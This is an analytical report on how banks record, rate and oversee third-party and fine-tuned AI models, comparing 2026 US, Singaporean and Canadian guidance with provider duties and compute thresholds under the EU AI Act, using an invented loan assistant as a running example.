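The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had noticed something similar when it reviewed the use of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The OCC found satisfactory risk management at many of the banks, but some had classified their AI and machine learning models as low risk, which meant the banks might review those models less often and under looser requirements. Some banks' risk assessments also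 didn't explicitly cover the risks and complexities particular to AI.

A model that sorts internal emails may deserve a low rating. Some low ratings could also result from the incentives that Oliver Wyman's participants described, or from staff filling in a form carelessly. Neither regulator gave a reason. A rating that is too low can delay the discovery of other errors in the model's inventory entry.

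The OCC has also issued 17 "matters requiring attention" (formal notices to correct a deficiency) about AI since its 2020 fiscal year. None came from the review of seven banks, and it is unclear from the total how many concerned an inventory. GAO found that the credit union regulator's guidance on model risk covers only models of interest rate risk, although credit unions also use models for lending and fraud detection. The regulator also has no authority to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, so it could not examine the vendor of a loan assistant.

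### Counting the same AI once or many times

The trade publication Risk.net surveyed 44 banks for *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a study it published in 2026. Some model risk teams, including at least one at a superregional (a large American regional bank), managed between 25 and 74 models. One of the largest US banks had between 2,500 and 4,999, at least 33 times as many.

Size and complexity must account for much of this range, but the method of counting could too. The loan assistant, the complaints chatbot and the fraud-alert tool all run on one base model. If the bank uses each of them in four countries, it could record one base model, three products or twelve approved uses. The number of entries is therefore almost useless for judging how complete an inventory is.

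A single entry for the base model would make it obvious that the three products can fail together, but it would give lending decisions and complaint handling the same risk rating. Twelve entries would give each use its own rating and owner, but readers might not notice that the uses are connected. The PRA warned in 2025 that a model can look unimportant in isolation while the same technique, used in several countries or portfolios, adds up to a larger risk. The techniques it analysed, such as random forests and gradient boosting, are mostly ones that banks train on their own data. The warning should apply more strongly to products that share a base model, because they share most of their training as well as the technique.

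Even the British survey doesn't have a settled unit of counting. The regulators reported the 2024 results as shares of use cases, while Wraight and DIGIT describe the 2026 results as shares of AI systems. If firms took those terms literally, one that used a single assistant for three purposes would have counted three use cases in 2024 and one system in 2026. Oliver Wyman's participants recommended grouping similar use cases so that firms could scale them up more efficiently. If a bank also grouped them in its inventory, the inventory would get shorter even though the bank's AI hadn't changed.

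A bank may also have more than one list. Risk.net found that banks were building generative AI governance in parallel with model risk management. Most had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was fragmented. If the AI committee and the model risk team each keep a list, the loan assistant could appear on both with different owners, or on neither because each team assumed the other had listed it.

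### What banks record after approval

The PRA also found that firms often used a model's tier to decide how frequently to monitor it, but generally set no numerical limits in their policies. It judged the monitoring too infrequent for AI, noting that a check every six months may not be enough for a model that recalibrates itself. The PRA suggested that firms add up small changes over time, define numerical triggers for a new validation and prepare fallback models. These recommendations don't show how many firms already do any of this.

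Many more firms have AI policies than carry out the monitoring and reviews those policies call for. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews.

Risk.net also asked banks about logs, the stored records of what users typed and what a model answered. A third kept none for their generative models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Roughly half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or to investigate incidents. Only one bank, a specialist European lender, said it kept and reviewed a complete record. The banks reported this themselves, but they have little reason to understate their record-keeping.

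Without logs, a bank can't compare the loan assistant's everyday recommendations before and after an update. It could also use logs to check whether loan officers have started using the assistant for tasks not listed in the purpose column, such as drafting rejection letters.

Some banks think the whole approach to validation has to change. The Bank of England (2026) held three discussions in late 2025, one with the largest international banks, one with other British banks and one with insurers. Several participants argued that traditional validation would become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because nobody can trace how such a model turns an input into an output. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results of the wider system. They were speaking to their own supervisor about the cost of its requirements, so they had an interest in seeing those requirements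 eased, although participants generally praised the PRA's existing principles. Their proposal also relies on monitoring, which only about half the firms in the later survey reported doing.

It is unclear whether banks have the staff for it. Oliver Wyman spoke to ten firms that were adapting to new British rules and found they had hired significantly more people. Risk.net spoke to 44 banks in several countries and found model risk teams taking on a growing AI workload with no increase in resources. Both findings could be right, since the two groups of firms differ.

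### Measuring what is missing

None of these figures comes from comparing a bank's inventory with an independent count of its AI. FINMA did assess whether inventories were complete but published no result. Firms' own descriptions of their AI can also be inaccurate. Officials of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that several of the roughly 30 investment advisers they examined in 2023 had misrepresented their use of AI.

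A bank could estimate its own gaps with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of a second catch carry a mark. Suppose the inventory lists 60 AI systems. A second team, which hasn't seen the list, searches contracts, invoices and network traffic and finds 50 systems, of which 30 are in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains 60% of what the second team found. If it contains 60% of everything, the total is

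$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

The two searches found 80 different systems between them, so about 20 have escaped both.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for AI inside bought software. If the vendor added a feature without changing the product's name or price, the staff who fill in the inventory and the team that reads the invoices could easily both miss it. In that case the bank has more than 100 systems, and the estimate is best read as a minimum. The two teams would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as one system.

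### What examiners ask for now

Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), published in June, cited three unnamed people who said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. The sources said examiners also asked about vendors, the vendors' subcontractors and "kill switches" for turning a system off. They said the examiners were trying to understand what banks were doing and had not so far required any particular answer. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC didn't respond.

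A map of this kind is close to an inventory arranged by use. Examiners may want the information in a form that lets them compare banks, so the request doesn't prove that the banks' existing inventories were inadequate. But without a good record of uses and suppliers to answer from, a bank would have to ask every department.

By October, supervisors were asking more specific questions. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption. US regulators were asking whether banks used AI agents in cyber defence, whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, and whether they used technology developed in China.

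The question about China is hard to answer from a list of vendors. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi, so a bank that listed the model under Cursor's name alone could have told an examiner in good faith that it used no Chinese models.

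## How have bank regulators changed what firms should record?

American regulators rewrote their guidance on inventories in the same year that their examiners began asking these questions. Singapore and Canada have also issued new guidelines, which take effect in 2027. The regulators differ most on whether a bank should list every model, every use of AI, or everything that counts as AI. The loan assistant belongs on only some of these lists.

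### A definition that leaves out the loan assistant

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The new guidance still defines a model as a method that uses theory to produce quantitative estimates, but the method must now also be "complex". The agencies explicitly exclude rule-based software with no such theory behind it and simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation. A spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts is therefore not a model, though a credit scorecard still is.

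The exclusion with the largest effect is in a footnote, where the agencies leave out generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent. For anything outside the guidance, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls.

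The loan assistant is therefore not covered. Even without the footnote, it might not have been covered, because a written summary is not a quantitative estimate. But a supervisor could then have argued that an assistant counts as a model if it attaches a probability of default to each recommendation.

The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic", so some cases are hard to classify. A vendor might fine-tune a base model to return only a fraud score. The base model's developer built it to generate text, but the score is the kind of number the definition covers. A bank might also use a language model to read income figures from payslips, then feed them into an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard is covered, and the agencies count input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, so the validator has good reason to test the language model. It is unclear whether the language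 model also needs its own inventory entry.

### From "should" to "common industry practice"

The 2011 guidance told banks that they should keep an inventory and suggested what to put in it. The new passage is much shorter.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep an inventory | Banks should | It is "common industry practice" |
| Models covered | In use, under development or recently retired | In use or under development |
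| Firm-wide list | A specific party should maintain one | No mention |
| Variations of a model | A separate, cross-referenced entry for any that needs its own validation | No mention |
| Contents | Purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs, components, last update, people responsible, validation dates and more | Enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all models together |

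The agencies now describe what banks do rather than instruct them. They also dropped the two suggestions that would have helped most with adapted models. Under the first, on variations of a model, a bank that retrained one fraud model for each of four countries would normally have had four cross-referenced entries. The second, to list a model's components, gave banks an obvious place to name a base model. Banks can still do both without the suggestions.

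Leaving retired models out of the inventory could also cause trouble. If an applicant complains in November about a refusal in May, the bank needs to know which model it was using in May, even if it has since replaced that model.

In its bulletin on the new guidance, the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the examiners' booklet with the 23 inventory fields. Its examiners have therefore lost the most detailed published list for comparing with a bank's entries.

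The new wording doesn't require banks to delete anything, and a large bank that has spent years building an inventory will probably keep it. The wording is better in one respect, because the test of an inventory is now whether the bank can understand its risks. But "sufficient information" is vague, and a bank that disagrees with its examiner about what is sufficient has little reason to accept the examiner's view.

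### Vendor models and shared weaknesses

The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a bought model's design, development data and performance, monitor it, and compare its output with real outcomes. If the bank has the product customised, it should document and evaluate the changes. These practices would make sense for the loan assistant, but the footnote excludes it from the guidance.

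In the passage, the agencies assume a short supply chain. They discuss what a bank should learn from its vendor, but not what the vendor should learn from its own suppliers. They also leave out advice from 2011 to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept the substance of the old guidance on shared weaknesses. Banks should assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including by looking for dependencies between models and "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies". A shared base model fits that description closely. However, the guidance does not cover the bank's loan assistant, complaints chatbot or fraud-alert tool if they are generative. A bank that followed the guidance literally would look for shared weaknesses among its scorecards but not among these three products, even though it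 knows they run on the same base model.

### Which banks it concerns, and what happens if they ignore it

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and most American banks are far below that threshold. Smaller banks are generally exempt unless they have unusually many or complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking.

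Even a bank above the threshold faces no direct penalty for departing from the guidance. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that an inventory entry is missing therefore can't criticise the bank for that alone. The examiner would have to show that the gap was part of something unsafe or illegal, which is much harder when nothing has yet gone wrong.

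The change is part of a wider dispute about how readily examiners should criticise banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

The 2011 document was also only guidance, and banks took it very seriously. An American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, classified it as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law concerns whether an agency must submit a document to Congress, so the classification didn't make the guidance binding on banks. But it supports the article's warning that the label "guidance" doesn't reliably indicate what examiners will expect. The new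 text includes an explicit promise of no criticism, which the old one lacked, and an examiner would find that promise hard to ignore.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In April the OCC and two other agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance. On 4 November 2026 the OCC returned to the subject with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and customer service. The name follows an executive order of that autumn. By "super intelligence" the OCC means the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes even a simple complaints chatbot. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, because its April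 guidance already covers other kinds.

The framework has 16 components, from data governance to internal audit, and examiners apply them to use cases. A bank may classify a use case's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has given the system and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

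That example shows how much the OCC's approach has changed since April. A rule-based agent with no statistical theory behind it would not have been a model under the joint guidance, even without the footnote on agentic AI. The guidance would not have covered the drafting tool either. Under the November framework, both are use cases, and the agent that moves money may deserve stricter controls.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is and isn't for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. Its inventory may link these limits to the system's ownership, provenance (where the system and its parts came from), autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements.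 The following example, with invented details, shows how such a record might look for the loan assistant.

| Item | Loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Summarising personal-loan applications and recommending a decision |
| Not designed for | Business loans; letters to applicants |
| Who can use it | Loan officers in personal lending |
| Data and systems it can reach | The application and the lending policy |
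| Actions it can take | None outside its own screen |
| Human review | A loan officer decides every case |
| Owner of the use case | Head of personal lending |
| Provenance | Fine-tuned by the vendor; base model according to the vendor's statement of March 2026 |
| Monitoring | Daily check; full test set after a known change |
| Continuity | Loan officers assess applications without it |

This record would show changes that a list of models might not. Suppose the bank connects the assistant to the system that sends letters and lets it refuse the weakest applications by itself while a manager watches a dashboard. The model is the same, but several rows of the record are now wrong. In the OCC's terms, the bank has moved from a human in the loop, who approves each output before anyone acts on it, to a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. The use case probably now belongs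 in a higher risk class.

The record is less helpful for changes made outside the bank. When the vendor moved to a newer base model in June, only the provenance row became wrong, and nobody at the bank would know unless the vendor mentioned it. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC lets a bank adapt the scope and frequency of its model risk work to how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. A bank could reasonably take that as a reason to test the assistant more often than a scorecard.

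The framework is weaker on shared dependencies. The OCC says it is not implying that banks must add up their AI risk, though it suggests that they consider interdependencies when rating a use case and include concentrations in internal reports. A bank could therefore rate its three products correctly, record that each depends on an outside model, and never notice that all three depend on the same one. Someone would find the connection only by searching all the provenance rows together, and only if the rows used the same name for the base model.

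### Does a framework for examiners change what banks record?

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no new regulatory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. Almost every suggestion to banks in the framework contains the word "may" or "could". Banks also don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank can include an AI loan assistant in its existing records on credit, compliance and operations, which avoids duplication but could scatter information about one product across several lists.

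Banks will probably pay attention anyway. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind, although it isn't legally binding. A bank whose examiner may ask about provenance has good reason to find out in advance. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that every routine examination by the OCC or the Federal Reserve now includes some discussion of AI.

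But a bank could prepare for examiners' questions by producing an accurate list the week before an examination, then let it go out of date. Such a list would be little use to the validator of a hosted model that changes without notice. The OCC tells examiners to match their scrutiny to the importance of each use, so they are more likely to check the loan assistant's record thoroughly than that of a tool for drafting internal memos. If the bank has given the assistant too low a rating, though, examiners may concentrate on other records instead.

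### Singapore, Canada and the American states

In a 2024 review of banks, the Monetary Authority of Singapore found that most kept an inventory of their AI. In November 2025 it consulted on draft guidelines that covered generative AI and agents. In the draft, it asked financial institutions to identify the AI they used, keep an accurate and up-to-date inventory of it, and rate its risk by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it. The authority issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later.

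Reliance is useful to rate because neither of the other two measures captures it. Two banks could buy the same loan assistant for the same number of applicants, but if only one has kept enough trained staff to assess loans by hand, a failure would hurt the other bank more.

Canada still asks firms to list models, but it defines them broadly. OSFI's Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027, defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. The result doesn't have to be a number, so the loan assistant counts, as it would under the British definition. The guideline also covers models from outside suppliers. However, a bank with three products built on one base model still has to decide whether it has one model, three or four.

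| | What to list | Third-party AI | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US joint guidance (SR 26-2) | Models that produce quantitative estimates | Vendor models, but no generative or agentic AI | No criticism for non-compliance | April 2026 |
| OCC examiner framework | Use cases, linked to owner and provenance | Included | No expectations for banks | November 2026 |
| Singapore's guidelines | AI the institution uses, as drafted in 2025 | Included in the draft | Not law, but observance can affect the regulator's view of a firm's risk | Effective October 2027 |
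| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Models, including AI whose output isn't a number | Included | Supervisory expectation | Effective May 2027 |

None of the four documents is a statute, so they differ less in legal force than they appear to. They do differ in what a supervisor can do when a bank doesn't follow them. In Singapore, a bank that ignores the guidelines commits no offence, but the regulator can take this into account when it assesses the bank's overall risk. In the United States, the agencies have ruled out even criticising a bank solely for not following their guidance.

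A bank that operates in all three countries would find it simpler to build one inventory that satisfies the broadest rule, and filter it for each regulator, than to keep separate inventories. The American exclusion would then have little effect on its records. It matters more for a purely domestic American bank, which has no foreign supervisor to ask for the missing entries.

Many small banks answer to state regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The very largest banks tend to have national charters and answer to the OCC. In September 2026 the state regulators' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It helps state examiners ask about AI at small banks, which the April guidance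 generally does not cover. Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is a resource for examiners, so two state banks with the same assistant could face different questions.

### Was the exclusion a mistake?

The agencies' only stated reason for leaving out generative AI was that it is new and changing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts this reason, arguing that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical but that banks still have to address the risks. There is a good technical case for leaving generative AI out, because a validator can't assess the theory behind an AI-generated summary in the way she assesses a scorecard's formula, and a rule requiring her to try might produce paperwork instead of useful tests.

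Others welcomed the change because it reduces the burden on banks. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, saw room for responsible innovation, American Banker reported. According to the article, rigid use of the 2011 guidance had created uncertainty and was slowing thoughtful deployment of language models. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Her approach also needs an inventory, because a bank has to know how it uses AI and rate the risk of each use before it can treat the low-risk ones more lightly.

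Critics object that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. American Banker supports the removal but sees danger in the lack of a replacement. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Certavixx Technologies warned that agentic systems could be too complex for ordinary model inventories while no other department owned them. Certavixx is a vendor and may benefit if regulators see a gap, but its concern is plausible because surveys had already found fragmented ownership of generative AI inside banks.

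State attorneys general have taken the criticism to Congress. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, describes them as wanting lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and often see a product only after it has harmed someone, so they naturally want firm duties set in advance, while a bank supervisor can ask questions privately at the next examination.

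Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the lack of new rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. He is right about many of the risks. Lending law still applies to a loan recommended by an assistant, and the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties already encourages banks to keep a complete inventory of their supplier relationships. An examiner could use that inventory to find the loan assistant's vendor, but not to find every product that shares the assistant's base model, because it lists only suppliers and the bank has no contract with the base model's developer.

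The argument that the old method doesn't fit generative AI is a good reason to change how banks validate it, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of the inventory. A bank can record that it uses a language model, who is responsible for it and which base model it runs on without understanding how the model produces a summary. In the April guidance, the agencies accept that risk management for models a bank considers immaterial may consist of identifying them and watching whether they become important. The agencies could have asked for the same minimum for generative AI and left further requirements until later.

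The best defense of the regulators is that they didn't yet know what each inventory entry should cover. If they had asked for an entry per model in April, banks might have spent a year building lists that described a shared base model once without showing the uses that matter. Advice from CIMCON, a vendor of risk management software, shows the difficulty. It recommends an entry for every generative AI tool, language model and agent in production, so the bank's three products would need at least four entries, one for each product and one for the model they share. Still, the OCC settled on the use case within seven months and kept the wording flexible, so the problem wasn't too hard to attempt.

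In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In May the law firm Goodwin published *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), about one of the OCC's regular risk reports. The examiners' framework followed in November, but there was still no sign of the joint request by early December.

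The framework is only a partial substitute because it guides the OCC's examiners and not those of the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A bank that answers to either of those agencies has no comparable federal document to consult about its loan assistant, so it has to decide what to record from its own policies and whatever its examiners ask. Banks and vendors can comment on the framework, which the OCC intends to revise in response to feedback.

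## Who answers for an adapted model under the EU AI Act?

A bank in the European Union has less room to decide this for itself. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is binding law backed by fines, and each firm's duties depend on what it does in the supply chain. The Act also covers companies elsewhere that sell in the EU, so an American vendor that sells a loan assistant to an EU bank has to follow it. The Act doesn't require a model inventory, but a bank can't work out its duties without knowing what it uses AI for, who made each product and who has changed it since.

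The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Banks and their vendors are therefore still preparing for most of the duties that a loan assistant creates for them.

### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model is roughly what engineers call a base model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. An AI system is what people use, and it consists of a model and at least an interface. The loan assistant is a system, and the base model inside it is a general-purpose model.

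A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The firms behind the loan assistant would have these roles:

| Firm | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities and for firms that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
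| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, test accuracy, assess conformity |
| Cloud company | Supplier to the vendor | Agree in writing what information and access the vendor gets |
| Bank | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs |

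The developer has further duties if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties include testing the model for serious dangers, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, education and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but excludes fraud detection from the entry on credit. So of the bank's three products that share a base model, the loan assistant is high-risk, the fraud-alert tool is not (at least under that entry), and the complaints chatbot mainly has to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. A single inventory entry for the base model would not show these differences.

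The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, provided they don't profile people. A tool that copies income figures from payslips into a form might qualify, but an assistant that recommends whether to lend almost certainly wouldn't. Splitting the assistant into several agents that each do a small part of the job wouldn't help either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover linked systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

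As a deployer, the bank would also have to tell applicants that it uses the assistant in decisions about them, and assess the assistant's effects on their fundamental rights before first using it. The bank would normally have to keep the assistant's logs for at least six months. Banks that keep no logs for their generative models will have to change their systems to comply.

### Three ways to become the provider

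Providers have much heavier duties than deployers, and a firm can become a provider without building anything. Article 25 sets out three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for the bank to become the provider is to put its own name or trademark on the vendor's loan assistant, even if it changes nothing else. The bank and the vendor may divide the obligations differently in their contract.

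A firm also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment (its check that the system meets the Act's requirements), and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a vendor assessed the assistant on the assumption that banks would add their own lending policies, a bank that does so therefore hasn't substantially modified it. Instructions to flag gaps in an applicant's employment history are harder to classify, because they could make the assistant less fair to people who have been ill. Article 25 covers any "other third-party", so read literally it might also apply to a base model's developer whose unannounced update alters a high-risk system, which would be strange because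 the developer may not know the system exists.

The third way is to change a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job candidates. In their view, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. Credit scoring is another of their examples. A loan officer who pastes an application into a general chatbot and asks whether to approve it could put the bank in the same position.

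| What the bank does | Likely role | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's loan assistant as instructed | Deployer | No |
| Offers the same assistant under the bank's own name | Provider | No |
| Fine-tunes the assistant on its own loans in a way the vendor didn't plan for, which affects its accuracy | Provider | Yes |
| Uses a general document summariser to assess applicants | Provider | No |

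Hacker and Holweg think the change of purpose is clearly defined and easy to avoid, as long as staff know which uses are high-risk. That seems optimistic for a bank where thousands of employees can use a chatbot. The Act also leaves some doubt about whether using a product against its maker's instructions is enough to change its "intended purpose", or whether a firm has to adopt the new use more deliberately. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, was still preparing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification.

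A bank could deal with some of this by recording its role under the Act, and the reason for it, in the inventory entry for each use. An entry might read, "Deployer, because we use the vendor's product for its stated purpose." Someone can then check this again when the instructions or the purpose change.

### What the original provider still owes

Once a downstream firm becomes the provider of a specific system, the original provider loses that status for that system but still has to help. In 2026 the European Union made this duty more specific, requiring the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing and validation. A bank's validator would benefit from all of these, and many validators would struggle to get them by negotiation.

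However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so vendors have a reason to specify this. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform helps banks and insurers build agents for investment research and customer checks. The company excludes high-risk uses. If a bank used such a platform to assess loan applicants anyway, it would probably become the provider and have no right to the help that a provider needs.

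Unique AI also shows how uncertain these roles still are. Based on a legal opinion, it considers itself a distributor in most deployments, meaning a firm that merely passes on other companies' systems. It reasons that it only adds prompts and retrieval and doesn't alter the underlying language model. Hacker and Holweg would probably disagree, because they hold that a firm that integrates a general-purpose model into a system becomes the provider of that system. The practical difference is small as long as nobody uses the platform for high-risk purposes.

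Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This gives a small vendor a legal basis for requesting terms that it might not otherwise be able to obtain from a large developer. The 2026 amendments made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

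The bank benefits only indirectly while it remains a deployer, because the agreement is between the vendor and its suppliers. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from Article 25(4), but not general-purpose models. This creates a practical problem with open-weight models, because a vendor that simply downloaded one has nobody to negotiate with, and the licence may be its only written agreement.

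Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and give it to firms that intend to build the model into their systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, inputs and outputs, the type and origin of its training data, and what a firm needs to integrate it. The vendor of the loan assistant can complain to the AI Office if it doesn't get this documentation. The bank would have a weaker claim, even if it became the system's provider by changing its purpose, because someone else would already have integrated the model into the product it was using.

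Developers of open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model presents systemic risk. Under the Commission's definition, a licence that forbids certain uses, like the one for Google's Gemma, doesn't qualify as open source.

### When does a modified model get a new provider?

The loan assistant's vendor has changed the weights of someone else's general-purpose model, so it might be the provider of a new model as well as of a system. The Act doesn't specify when changing a model makes a company the provider of a new one, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

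A downstream firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the firm used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For some large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

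*C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose the vendor started from a model with 70 billion weights that its developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens:

$$C_{\text{original}} \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

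A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The vendor then fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens, which at 1,000 tokens per loan file is 10,000 files:

$$C_{\text{fine-tuning}} \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{6}) = 4.2 \times 10^{18}$$

The vendor uses one 500,000th of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. The vendor would therefore reach the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which is 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion loan files. With a small adapter, the vendor would use even less computing per file.

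Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of the Act's general thresholds.

| What the vendor knows | Threshold in operations | Tokens needed to reach it with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
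| Figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 79 billion |
| Figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 7.9 trillion |

This model is below the 10²⁵ FLOP line for presuming systemic risk, so if the vendor doesn't know the model's training compute, the threshold it must stay under is 63 times lower. The vendor's own compute would still be only about 1/8,000 of that lower threshold.

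Cursor may be an exception. Its own training reportedly accounted for 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, its coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi. If so, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot had (0.85 ÷ 0.15), far above the one-third threshold. Composer would also have to count as a general-purpose model, and the AI Office first suggested that coding models were too narrow to qualify. Hacker and Holweg objected that code runs everything from trading systems to medical devices. The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and don't list coding among their examples of narrow models.

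Even then, Cursor would have to document only its changes to Kimi and the data it used to make them. A firm can face a much larger task if it builds a product for the EU market on a model whose developer is outside the EU and has clearly ruled out the model's use in the EU. The firm then counts as the model's provider even if it hasn't changed any weights, and it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

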